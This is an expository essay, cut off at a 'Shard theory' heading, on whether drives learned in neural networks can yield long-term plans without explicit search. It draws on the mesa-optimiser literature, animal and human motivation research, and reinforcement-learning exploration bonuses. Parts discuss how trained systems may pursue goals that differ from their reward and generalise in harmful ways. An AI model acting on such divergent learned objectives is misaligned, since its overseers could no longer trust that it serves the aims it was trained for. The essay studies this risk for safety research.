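# Learned drives in neural networks and whether they can produce long-term plans

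## What are drives, plans and explicit optimisation?

People and animals have drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for approval. A drive is a standing tendency to bring about one kind of thing, and its strength varies with the situation and the creature's own state. Hunger, for example, is stronger when someone smells bread or has skipped lunch. Drives lead people to make long plans and carry them out, even though people were never given a formula to maximise. It is an open question whether training can give artificial neural networks similar drives, and whether such drives could produce coherent long-term plans in a network that never searches for the best plan.

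In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) illustrates the human case with his own fridge. Evolution gave him hunger rather than the specific behaviour of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, and he worked out for himself that the fridge was the best way to satisfy that hunger. He contrasts this with evolution's more mechanical products, such as an insect that mates with anything that has a red dot on its back and will therefore also try to mate with a Japanese flag.

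The insect has a reflex, in which a particular stimulus triggers a particular response even when the response is no longer useful. A drive such as hunger fixes only the kind of result, food, and leaves the means open. A goal is narrower than a drive, since it is the outcome someone pursues on a given occasion, here the cheese. A plan is a represented sequence of future actions or subgoals that influences what the person does now. Opening the fridge door is one step in such a plan and also an instrumental goal, which a person pursues only because it helps them reach something else.

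Behaviour can look planned without a represented plan behind it. Someone who goes to the fridge every evening may have no plan, because the end of a television programme triggers the walk to the kitchen and the sight of the kitchen triggers the reach for the door. An onlooker could not tell that evening from one on which the person thought of the cheese first and then got up. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander suspects that the line between instinct and planning is less clear in real life than in his example, with many levels in between.

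### How training by reward works

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a description of a situation into an output. We can see how training sets these weights in a small computer game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with walls, up to ten keys and up to ten chests. The mouse needs a key to collect a chest. Each chest earns a reward of +1, and keys earn nothing.

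Reward here means a number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that preceded it, and it need not involve any feeling. At first the weights are random and the mouse wanders. For each position the network outputs a probability for every possible move, and eventually the mouse reaches a key and then a chest by chance. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the moves that came before the reward, then adjusts the weights to make those moves more likely. Moves that lead to less reward than usual become less likely. This method is called gradient descent, and after a very large number of these small corrections the mouse reaches keys and chests efficiently. The resulting rule, which determines what the system does given what it observes, is called its policy.

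Many training methods also produce a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. In the usual notation it estimates

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the present situation, r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and E the average over what might happen. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is one chest on the board. If the mouse holds a key and will reach the chest on its third step, the situation is worth 0.9², or 0.81. If it must first make a detour for a key and will reach the chest on its eleventh step, the situation is worth 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. So the estimate goes up when the mouse picks up a key, even though the designers attached no reward to keys.

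A world model is an internal representation that predicts the results of an action, for instance that a step to the left will take the mouse into a wall. Researchers call a system model-free if it learns or chooses from stored values alone, and model-based if it also uses predictions from a world model. A system with a world model can search by generating several candidate routes, predicting where each one leads, evaluating the results and choosing the best. Programmers can write this procedure by hand, as they do in chess programs, or training might produce it inside a network without anyone intending it.

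Once training ends, the reward is no longer used, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. If those weights contain a standing tendency to seek keys, the mouse has a learned drive, which is a drive that training left in the network, as opposed to the reward signal that the designers wrote. With three keys and ten chests, a mouse that values keys in their own right behaves almost like one that fetches them only to open chests, though it may pick them up a little too early. The two behave differently when there are ten keys and three chests, because the first mouse then makes long detours for keys it does not need.

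### The 2019 definition of an optimiser

Much of the discussion of what training might produce inside a network goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The term explicit optimisation refers to this kind of search.

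This definition concerns what goes on inside a system, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap. An image classifier does not qualify either, because training has shaped it to make few errors but it does not itself search for ways to make fewer. Gradient descent does qualify, because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, there are two optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues call the second a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix that they use as the opposite of "meta". Its objective is whatever did well enough in training, which may differ from the reward.

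They put people in this class. They say plants merely carry out heuristics (rules of thumb) that evolution selected, while human brains also run goal-directed optimisation, with objectives that differ from evolution's. Their example is the decision not to have children. They do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger explained to Daniel Filan why a definition of optimisation should refer to a network's internals. Two networks can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for whatever serves its objective and the other has accumulated heuristics that happen to give the same answers. Hubinger argued that the two will behave very differently in unfamiliar situations. He also expects training to favour search, because it is a relatively simple procedure that carries over well to new problems. Nobody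 can estimate how often training will produce optimisers without knowing what an optimiser looks like inside.

His example supports a narrower claim, that two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A network learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may head for the exit or for the arrow, and an observer could not have predicted which from its behaviour in training. The example does not show that search and heuristics lead to different behaviour, since a network using either one could head for either target.

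Hubinger and colleagues worry about a coherent system, one whose choices at different times and in different situations serve the same aims, steadily pushing the world in one unsafe direction. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for this coherence. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent aims. If it is not necessary, a system could be coherent without being an optimiser in their sense.

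### Barnett's objection

Later in 2019 Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that people do not meet the definition, although they are supposed to be its prime example, because most human optimisation is implicit. One reader objected in the comments that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans just as the definition describes, and another mentioned people trying to get out of debt. Barnett granted that someone who lists every option and its cost in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count, but he had in mind more ordinary actions, such as walking about, looking for food and doing a job. He suggested, without citing an experiment, that in these cases the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so the heuristics that propose them do most of the selecting before the brain compares any options.

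People disagree about what makes an objective "explicit". One commenter asked whether an objective stored in the connections of a neural network would count. Barnett thought it would not, because an explicit objective is one that somebody could easily extract, and he predicted that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very hard. This criterion is usable but awkward, because a brain or a network could become an optimiser when the tools for reading it improve, even if the system itself stays the same. Hubinger's position was looser than either side's. He reserved the term "optimiser" for systems that carry out search. He was not sure whether people qualify, but leaned towards saying that they do, though they are far from the central case.

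Barnett's other example is a simple feedforward network trained on chests and keys, a game he devised. Information passes through such a network once, from input to output, without loops. Going to the nearest key is a good way to get reward in this game, and a small network can learn to do it. The network learns only a simple rule, which is to follow the wall if no key is in sight and otherwise move towards the key. Someone watching would think that the agent wants as many keys as possible and is looking for the best way to get them. The network selects between options only at the very end, when it picks the move with the highest score. If that step counted as search, image classifiers would count too, because they pick the highest-scoring label in the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues deliberately excluded classifiers.

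Barnett's example is a thought experiment about what a trained network could be doing, and he did not examine a real one. It still shows that a system can look like a key-maximiser, and go wrong as one would on many boards, without doing any search. He therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", which he took from Hjalmar Wijk, for cases where a system trained for one thing brings about another in use, with results so bad that people would rather it had failed completely.

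### Three levels

That definition may be too broad, because it covers any harmful behaviour in new circumstances, whether or not the system has anything like a goal. In the discussion under Barnett's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, separated three levels. At the most general level, the trained system goes wrong in some arbitrary way. At the middle level, it goes wrong in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the one that training rewarded. At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is.

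Shah worried about the middle level, but thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific one. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, agreed with him in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. Mikulik was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it.

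Learned drives belong at this middle level. A drive for keys is directed at something other than what earned the reward, but it doesn't require a search or a utility function. Shard theory is one attempt to describe what such a system might look like inside. In this theory, a network's values are sets of influences on its decisions, formed by past rewards.

The middle level can also be too broad, since on a purely behavioural reading anything has an objective, even a brick or a bottle cap, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. Shah spoke of goals in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had goals because that helps to predict it. Mikulik replied that goals involve more than an observer's stance, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain. The definition of a drive also helps, because an observer can look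 for a tendency that grows and fades with circumstances, which a bottle cap does not have.

Whether a system has a drive, whether it plans, and whether it plans by search are separate questions, and the answers differ across the cases so far.

| Case | Has a drive? | Plans? | Plans by search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Insect that courts red dots by reflex | No | No | No |
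| Barnett's key-seeking agent | Yes, a thin one | No | No |
| Hungry person who thinks of the cheese and then gets up | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Chess program that compares sequences of moves | No, its programmers fixed its aim | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is the relevant one for neural networks. Alexander presented his fridge story as a case of mesa-optimisation, but it fits both a comparison of several possible snacks and a single idea that came to mind and seemed good enough.

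### Dividing the work between training and action

Which parts of a long plan did training compute in advance, and which parts does the system compute while it acts? This question is more testable than whether the system is "really" an optimiser, which people tend to argue about without resolving. For Barnett's agent, training computed nearly everything in advance. The agent learned a rule for pursuing keys because they lead to reward, so the network only has to locate the nearest key when it acts. In the fridge example, the person works out a route to satisfy a hunger that comes from evolution. A chess program can combine an evaluation of positions learned in training with looking ahead during the game.

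The division shows up when a stored rule gives a poor answer. Suppose the mouse is in a straight corridor with one key four steps to its left and two keys to its right, three and twelve steps away. If it follows the nearest-key rule, it goes right, then left, then right again, taking 26 steps. Going left first takes 20. A mouse that turns left has taken account of more than the nearest key. One success proves little, since training might have stored a better rule ("clear the shorter side first"), so the experimenter needs new layouts on which the likely stored rules fail. Even if the mouse succeeds on those, it may have worked out its route by some method other than comparing whole routes.

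To go further, researchers have to look inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's internal activity. Steering means changing that activity while the network runs to see how its behaviour changes. Suppose that before the mouse moves, a probe can read which key the mouse will visit last, and that changing the activity the probe reads changes the mouse's first step. Then the network's representation of a future step is influencing its present action, so it has a plan, whether or not it compared that plan with another.

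## How do hunger, curiosity and approval-seeking lead animals and people to plan?

The best-studied examples of drives leading to plans are in animals and people. Scientists understand hunger better than curiosity or the wish for approval, because hunger depends on bodily quantities they can measure. But hunger passes after a meal, and many human plans run for months or years.

### Hunger

Physiologists explain eating by homeostasis, the body's tendency to hold variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set-point. When the level drops, the animal eats. This leaves out how the animal finds food in a complicated and changing place. Theories of learning from reward cover that part, but they don't explain what makes something rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*,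 joined the two. In their model a drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set-point, and the reward from a meal is the amount by which that distance falls:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

An animal's drive for food can be measured as the distance between its energy level and its set-point, and a meal is worth the amount by which it reduces that drive. Suppose the set-point is 100, the animal's level is 60 and each meal adds 30. The first meal raises the level to 90 and reduces the drive from 40 to 10, so it is worth 30. The second raises the level to 120, which is 20 above the set-point, so the drive increases from 10 to 20. The second meal is therefore worth minus 10 and works as a punishment, even though the food is the same.

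In this simple version, a meal of 30 is worth no more to an animal at 40 than to one at 60. Real rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, so Keramati and Gutkin let the drive grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 1,500 to the animal at 60 (40² − 10²) and 2,700 to the animal at 40 (60² − 30²). Their full formula also combines several needs:

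D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is one variable, such as energy or water, h* is its set-point, and n is larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from hunger alone is again the squared distance from the set-point. If the animal whose energy is at 60 is also 60 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 340 instead of 1,500, because most of the total drive is now thirst, which food does not reduce. Experimenters have seen this kind of competition between needs, for example when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. An animal's priorities can therefore change from one hour to the next without any new learning.

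The model discounts later rewards, so the timing of gains and losses matters. For example, two animals might both start at a level of 60 and end at 90. One eats straight away, while the other falls to 20 before eating its way up to 90. Without a discount, both collect a total reward of 30, since the second animal loses 40 and then gains 70, even though it came much closer to starving. With a discount, the second animal's later gain counts for less, so the first animal collects more reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with a discount, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set-points, provided later deviations are discounted too.

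That proof concerns which behaviour is best, but an animal may arrive at such behaviour without planning. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol. Their temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop faded away over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that could either start warming itself at the signal or do nothing. Warming led to smaller deviations from the set-point, so the agent came to choose it more often. A learner like this can therefore prepare for a future need without representing the future.

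Animals also need to experience reward well before they digest what they consume. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the benefit of food or water from its taste and smell. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although water quenches thirst by either route. The same idea would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. The animal seeks the estimated benefit, and can keep seeking it even when the estimate is wrong.

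Hunger returns some hours after a meal. But people who have just had lunch still buy food for the weekend, so something other than hunger must sustain the plan when they aren't hungry.

### Curiosity

Nobody has found a set-point for curiosity. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) recounts that researchers coined the phrase "intrinsic reward" after they saw monkeys spend long periods on complex puzzles that earned them nothing. Even information with no practical use can produce brain responses similar to those for food or water.

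Researchers have explained curiosity in several ways. In his information-gap account, the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and stop being curious once they have the answer. Learning-progress accounts tie interest to how fast a person's predictions are improving, so people lose interest in a subject once they have mastered it or find that there is nothing to learn. Both accounts imply that curiosity about any one thing runs out. A third possibility is that people like whatever they have rarely encountered. Engineers have given artificial agents reward bonuses based on these ideas.

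Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, devised a task in which these accounts predict different behaviour. They analysed data from 57 people who moved among 61 images by clicking on one of three disks below each image. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each person had to reach a goal five times. A chain of six images led to the goals. At the fourth image, one disk led to a region of 50 images that held no money. Two of the three disks below each of those images led to another of the 50 at random. The researchers arranged the odds so that each person would in practice reach the same goal every time, which paid 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others.

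The participants kept going back to the random region, although someone who wants information should lose interest once the only thing left to learn about it is that it is random. Those whose goal paid 2 francs had reason to look for a better one, but they searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some who had already found the 4-franc goal also went in, although they knew that no goal paid more. The participants weren't lost, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path to the goal.

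Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to these choices. The best one rewarded people for reaching images they had rarely seen, and by the fifth round it predicted over 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% by chance. It has about 30 parameters, and the researchers think it summarises the behaviour but may not match the thinking behind it. They also studied people looking for money. A reader curious about who committed the murder in a novel may well lose that curiosity on the last page, as the information-gap account predicts.

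In the fitted model, the novelty of the random region adds value to the steps that lead there. A person at the first image makes three moves along the chain to reach the fourth, then leaves the chain. Curiosity can lead people through a route of several steps, but it can also lead them away from a better route, as it did with those who already knew the way to 4 francs. An answer can satisfy curiosity about a single question within seconds, but the liking for new things may last as long as new things keep coming, and it could keep a scientist at work for decades.

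### Approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, thinks the wish for approval explains much of human behaviour. His *Social drives 2* (2025) proposes an innate "Approval Reward" that makes people feel pleasure when their friends, or people they admire, have good feelings about them, and displeasure when those feelings are bad. He traces the wish for credit, the pursuit of status and the following of norms to this reward. Its effect depends heavily on whose approval is at stake. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds, whom they look up to, and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

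Byrnes attributes approval to a circuit deep in the brain that, according to his *Social drives 1*, also produces sympathy, pleasure at an enemy's suffering and a fourth reward he calls "Provocation Reward". This is a hypothesis, and as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

The most useful part of his account for explaining long plans is his claim that imagined approval is also rewarding, though only faintly. He guesses that a typical person may briefly imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, though nobody has measured this. For example, when he finds a nice turn of phrase in his own writing, he feels pleased, and he suspects that he is faintly imagining readers who admire it. Real praise for a book may be years away, but a writer who can imagine some of it on every page has a reason to keep writing in the meantime.

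Imagined approval would also explain why people often follow norms when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks that people who are certain they won't get caught still feel some reluctance, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which others did find out. He compares this to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. The effect may be very small, and he expects people to break some norms when they are confident of getting away with it.

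The drive for approval may not switch off as hunger does. Byrnes does not give it a set-point, and he thinks it partly explains why powerful people, who already receive a lot of approval, still tend to surround themselves with flatterers. The drive acts over periods as short as a glance or as long as a career, and people can satisfy it in different ways. For example, a person whose friends look down on their interests can take up new interests, hide the old ones or find new friends.

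### From a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes uses the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, to explain how a drive leads to a plan, in an account he revised in January 2026. The example begins before he has tasted the cake. Over the years, his brain has built a world model by predicting what he will see, hear and feel next. The model includes cakes, bakeries, telephones and himself. Building it does not depend on reward, because his brain can check each prediction against what he then senses.

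When he takes a bite of the cake, innate circuits in his brainstem react to the taste with salivation, hormones and pleasure, much more strongly than his brain had predicted. The error corrects a set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, that take whatever he is thinking as input. From then on, they predict something good whenever a thought activates the concept of eating this cake, so his innate reaction to certain tastes now extends to an idea in his world model.

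Next, the value spreads to earlier thoughts. Since childhood, his idle thoughts about things he wanted have sometimes led to ideas for getting them, then to a workable plan, and finally to getting them. The brain gives each stage some of the value of what tends to follow it, much as the mouse in the chest game learned to value situations more when it had a key. A daydream about cake is slightly pleasant, thinking of a possible way to get some is better, and deciding to ring the bakery is better still.

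On this account, the brain keeps a thought if its value is positive and drops it if its value is negative. Each step towards a real plan raises the value and each step back towards daydreaming lowers it, so after a series of thoughts the person picks up the phone. The person evaluates these thoughts one at a time and never needs to compare several complete plans. The process is like climbing a hill in fog by taking whichever step goes up, and it counts as a search only if the term is used loosely.

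One way to measure how close a thought is to real cake is by how strongly it activates the concept of eating cake. Eli Tyre objected that this measure ranks thoughts in the wrong order. Vividly imagining eating the cake activates the concept far more than looking up a cash machine on a map, in order to get money, buy eggs and milk and bake one, but only going to the cash machine is likely to lead to cake. If people valued thoughts by this measure, they would fantasize about cake instead of planning how to get it.

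Byrnes replied that some signal in the brain must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart by introspection. The brain would learn early that this signal predicts good outcomes. Fantasy would keep a little value, because it sometimes leads to a plan and because imagining a pleasure is itself mildly pleasant. He rewrote his account so that it no longer depends on what the signal is. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't identify the signal, which is the most important part of the mechanism.

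Another reader asked why people's thoughts stay on cake instead of moving to something equally pleasant, such as lying under a weighted blanket. Byrnes answered that much of the pleasure of a blanket comes at the moment of getting under it, so the thought of already lying there has little value. This explains the blanket example, but the value of single thoughts does not explain why someone who wants cake and wants to see a friend equally strongly finishes one plan before starting the other.

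### Acting for a need before feeling it

Suppose Byrnes wants the cake for next week but feels sick today. He knows he will enjoy it by then, but when he picks up the phone to order, his brain predicts that the call will lead to eating, and the thought of eating disgusts him now. He suggests two ways he might still place the order. His general sense that the cake is good may outweigh the disgust, or he may picture himself as someone with foresight who doesn't get stuck in the moment. By his account of self-image, the appeal of that picture comes largely from approval, so in the second case the wish for approval would keep him planning for food while he has no appetite.

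The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. An experiment with salt shows how much other animals can do without that ability. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever, briefly inserted into the cage, always came before a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to dislike the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever appeared again, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it.

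The rats did this before they had tasted the salt while short of sodium, so they could not have learned from the taste that salt was now good, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains for a similar experiment. A stored value cannot explain the result either, because every experience with the lever had been bad. The homeostatic model can explain it if the rat also predicts what the lever brings. Salt has a negative reward when sodium is at its set-point, because more would overshoot it, but the reward becomes positive once sodium drops and the same amount brings the body closer to the set-point. The brain's reward system changes in the same direction. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats' dopamine neurons became less active than normal when the animals tasted salt, but after sodium depletion the same taste produced larger peaks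 in activity than sugar had in earlier work.

The rats had never felt this need before, but they felt it during the test, so the experiment does not contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It doesn't show planning either, because the lever was in front of them and gnawing it was not a way to get salt.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead a change in an animal's needs can guide its behavior. In some experiments, rats whose needs had changed often had to taste a food in their new condition before they changed how hard they worked for it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes concludes that when a decision's effects are more than a few seconds away, rodents seem to rely only on a general sense of good and bad, which they have to update by experience. But experiments going back to 1968 found that rats newly short of salt would return to places linked with it,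 and even work for it. If those results hold, rats can use what they know about salt to seek it when it is out of reach.

Western scrub-jays, which hide food and collect it later, provide a closer test. In 2007 Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge gave jays breakfast in one compartment on some mornings and kept them in another without breakfast on the others. When the birds unexpectedly got nuts one evening, they could hide them in either compartment, and they hid more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, the group let jays eat their fill of one food before hiding food. The birds came to hide the food they would want when they collected it, even though they had just eaten their fill of it.

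Sceptics reply that a jay could learn to connect a place with hunger, or hiding a certain food with a better meal later, without representing any future need. The animals that warmed up before an injection of alcohol show that preparation can come from this kind of learning. The first jay experiment is harder to explain this way, because the birds had had no chance to learn from hiding food there. But a bird that hides food wherever it has felt hungry would also pass the test.

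### Do people plan by search?

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how people think ahead. It defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the action with the highest expected value. This definition requires search, so a hungry person who thinks of cheese and simply gets up to get it would not be planning. Most of the research it reviews therefore examines how people search, and less often whether they do.

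Nobody can consider every possible sequence of actions when planning, because K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ sequences. Even three options over ten steps give 59,049. Researchers usually specify a method that searches only some of these sequences, fit it to people's choices, and test how well it predicts those choices.

The most influential experiment is the two-step task. A person picks one of two symbols, A or B. Each usually leads to its own second pair of symbols, but occasionally leads to the other's pair. The person then picks a symbol from that second pair, which sometimes wins money. Suppose someone picks A, lands in the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to pick A again because A came before the win, while a model-based learner will tend to switch to B because B leads to the winning pair more often. People's choices show a mixture of both.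 But later researchers found that a more sophisticated model-free learner can look model-based, and that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look model-free.

Other tasks show how people save effort when planning. In one, participants moved through a network of states where each move won or lost points, and the best route began with a large loss. They looked ahead along several branches but dropped those that seemed unpromising. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which a person simulates a few steps and then relies on stored values from earlier learning for later steps. This scheme reproduces people's tendency to plan less deeply under time pressure and to act more from habit after practice.

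Evidence from longer games supports the same conclusion. A version of tic-tac-toe played on a four-by-nine board, where players need four in a row, has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. One model predicts individual people's moves in this game well. It scores positions by simple patterns, expands the most promising moves first and sometimes overlooks a pattern. When researchers fitted it to players of different strengths, they found that stronger players look further ahead. In 12.5 million online chess games, players thought longer in positions where further calculation would improve their move more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess experts' skill comes from deeper search and how much from recognising patterns.

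Brain recordings give more direct evidence of planning. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells that represent places become active in sequences that run ahead along the possible paths, and these sequences closely match where the rat then goes. In people, researchers have detected simulated steps 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step. At this scale, some animals and people represent possible futures before they choose, although representing a path doesn't necessarily mean that the brain compares it with every other path.

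Planning over a week or a decade may work differently. Elias Schmied argued in May 2026 that most long-term human planning consists of separate patterns of behaviour that people learn from each other. In the case of Byrnes's cake, Schmied thinks Byrnes picked up the habit of ordering food in advance from other people, perhaps along with an image of himself as disciplined. Schmied likes cake too but says he has never thought of ordering food a week ahead. School-leavers look at colleges because that is normal at their age. Company founders acquire the habits that go with the role, such as hard work and asking for help, and the role brings status. Schmied thinks people look goal-directed because, over thousands of years, others copied the patterns that worked.

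Schmied relies on introspection and everyday examples, and says he knows little about the relevant fields. He also argues that if a reward comes a week after someone orders a cake, it comes too late to teach them to place the order. But a person can hear that bakeries take orders, add this to their world model and use it when they want a cake, so they don't need the delayed reward to learn to order one.

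There is better evidence for the importance of other people. Molinaro and Collins describe "goal contagion", in which people take up goals that they see others pursue. They also report experiments in which people set off for one of two equally distant targets on a grid, and a disruption then moved them closer to the other one. Most kept going to the first target, although a person who searched afresh at every step would have switched. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that people ordinarily feel that unorthodox plans chosen purely for their results are rare and suspicious, and he connects such intuitions with approval.

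Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody had to be the first to store grain or order a cake in advance, whether by thinking ahead or by luck. A reader of Byrnes's account of norms similarly argued that approval can sustain a custom of punishing people who break norms, but that nobody could have expected approval for doing so before the custom existed. Byrnes agreed that other motives must have started it. The four-in-a-row game is also hard to fit into Schmied's account, because the players were new to it and had few patterns to copy, yet still looked several moves ahead.

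But a game has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, and a student leaving school has no such list. The student may carefully compare three colleges without ever asking whether to go to college at all. In that case the student searches, but other people have already done most of the selecting, much as Barnett thought heuristics do before anyone compares options. Kuperwajs and colleagues consider it an open question whether results from constrained laboratory tasks hold in ordinary life. Until someone tests people on unfamiliar problems that last for months, a long human plan is weak evidence that the person found it by search.

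## How could training give a neural network drives?

Evolution gave people drives such as hunger, but a neural network usually starts with random weights, so any drive it has must come from training. Designers can reward something like curiosity, hoping that the network acquires a matching tendency. Rewarding some other result, such as opening chests, can leave the network with a tendency to seek things associated with that result, such as keys. A network that learns to predict human writing can also pick up the tendencies of the people who wrote it, without any reward.

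### Rewards for curiosity and control

In many tasks, reward is so rare that an agent acting at random never finds any, so engineers often add a bonus for exploring. In one common version, a second network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is worse. A new room brings a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks as the predictions improve, and the agent then gets more reward by going somewhere new. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 games and simulated environments with only a bonus of this kind. Many of the agents made good progress, although they never received the game's own score.

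The bonus fails when something stays unpredictable. Suppose a television in a maze shows one of ten pictures at random on each step. The best possible predictor gives each picture a probability of 1/10, so its error, measured as −log(probability), stays at about 2.3 however long it trains. The error for an ordinary corridor falls towards zero. The agent therefore collects the largest bonus by standing in front of the television. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let agents change the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly, though some still got there after longer training.

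A bonus for learning progress avoids this problem in principle, because it rewards the fall in error. If the error in a corridor drops from 2 to 1.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.5, while the television's error stays at 2.3 and brings no reward. Progress is hard to measure, though, because a noisy error goes up and down by chance even when the predictor has learned nothing.

Other designers reward control over the future. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what it later observes. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A mouse in an open space that can stay put or move in four directions can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In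 a dead end it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit. A reward for empowerment would push the mouse out of dead ends, and probably towards keys if keys open doors, whatever it later wanted to do.

None of these bonuses is itself a drive. Like other rewards, they usually stop when training ends, and the tendency they leave in the weights may not match them. An agent trained in front of the television might have a drive for unpredictable things, or only a habit of approaching bright rectangles. To find out which, an experimenter could freeze the television on one picture and put a machine that rolls dice in the next room. An agent with the drive should eventually leave for the dice, while one with the habit should stay with the screen. Designers can also keep the bonus running so that the agent goes on learning from it. The bonus then works more like the innate circuits that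 make sugar pleasant, but it is still distinct from the tendencies it produces.

Designers sometimes reward a drive by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. In the chest game, a designer might add a reward of 0.2 for each key to speed up learning. On a board with ten keys and three chests, the seven spare keys are then worth 1.4, more than a chest. A mouse that makes long detours for them is collecting reward that the designer assigned. In the original game, keys earned nothing, so a drive for them would have to come from how training changes the weights.

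### What reward leaves in the weights

Researchers call learning from reward reinforcement learning. In its simplest form for neural networks, the policy gradient method, each correction follows this rule:

change in weights = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that increases the log of that probability fastest. A is how much better than usual things went afterwards, and α is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the mouse turns towards a key it can see with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a single weight. When w is 0, the mouse turns half the time. If it turns and the result is better than usual by 1, then with α = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability rises to about 51.2%.

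Reward enters this rule only as part of the multiplier A. The network doesn't need to observe or represent the reward. The correction strengthens the link between seeing a key and turning towards it, along with any accidental links that were active at the time. If the wall behind the key was blue, the mouse also becomes slightly more likely to turn towards blue walls. Later corrections weaken that link about as often as they strengthen it if wall colours vary, but the link survives if every key in training hangs on a blue wall.

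In his 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, David Udell infers that a simple learner in a complicated world will acquire many stand-ins for reward at once. Anything the network can represent gains some lasting influence if it helps bring about a little more reward. Random movements that came before a reward mostly fade, because they come before bad results just as often.

### Shard theory

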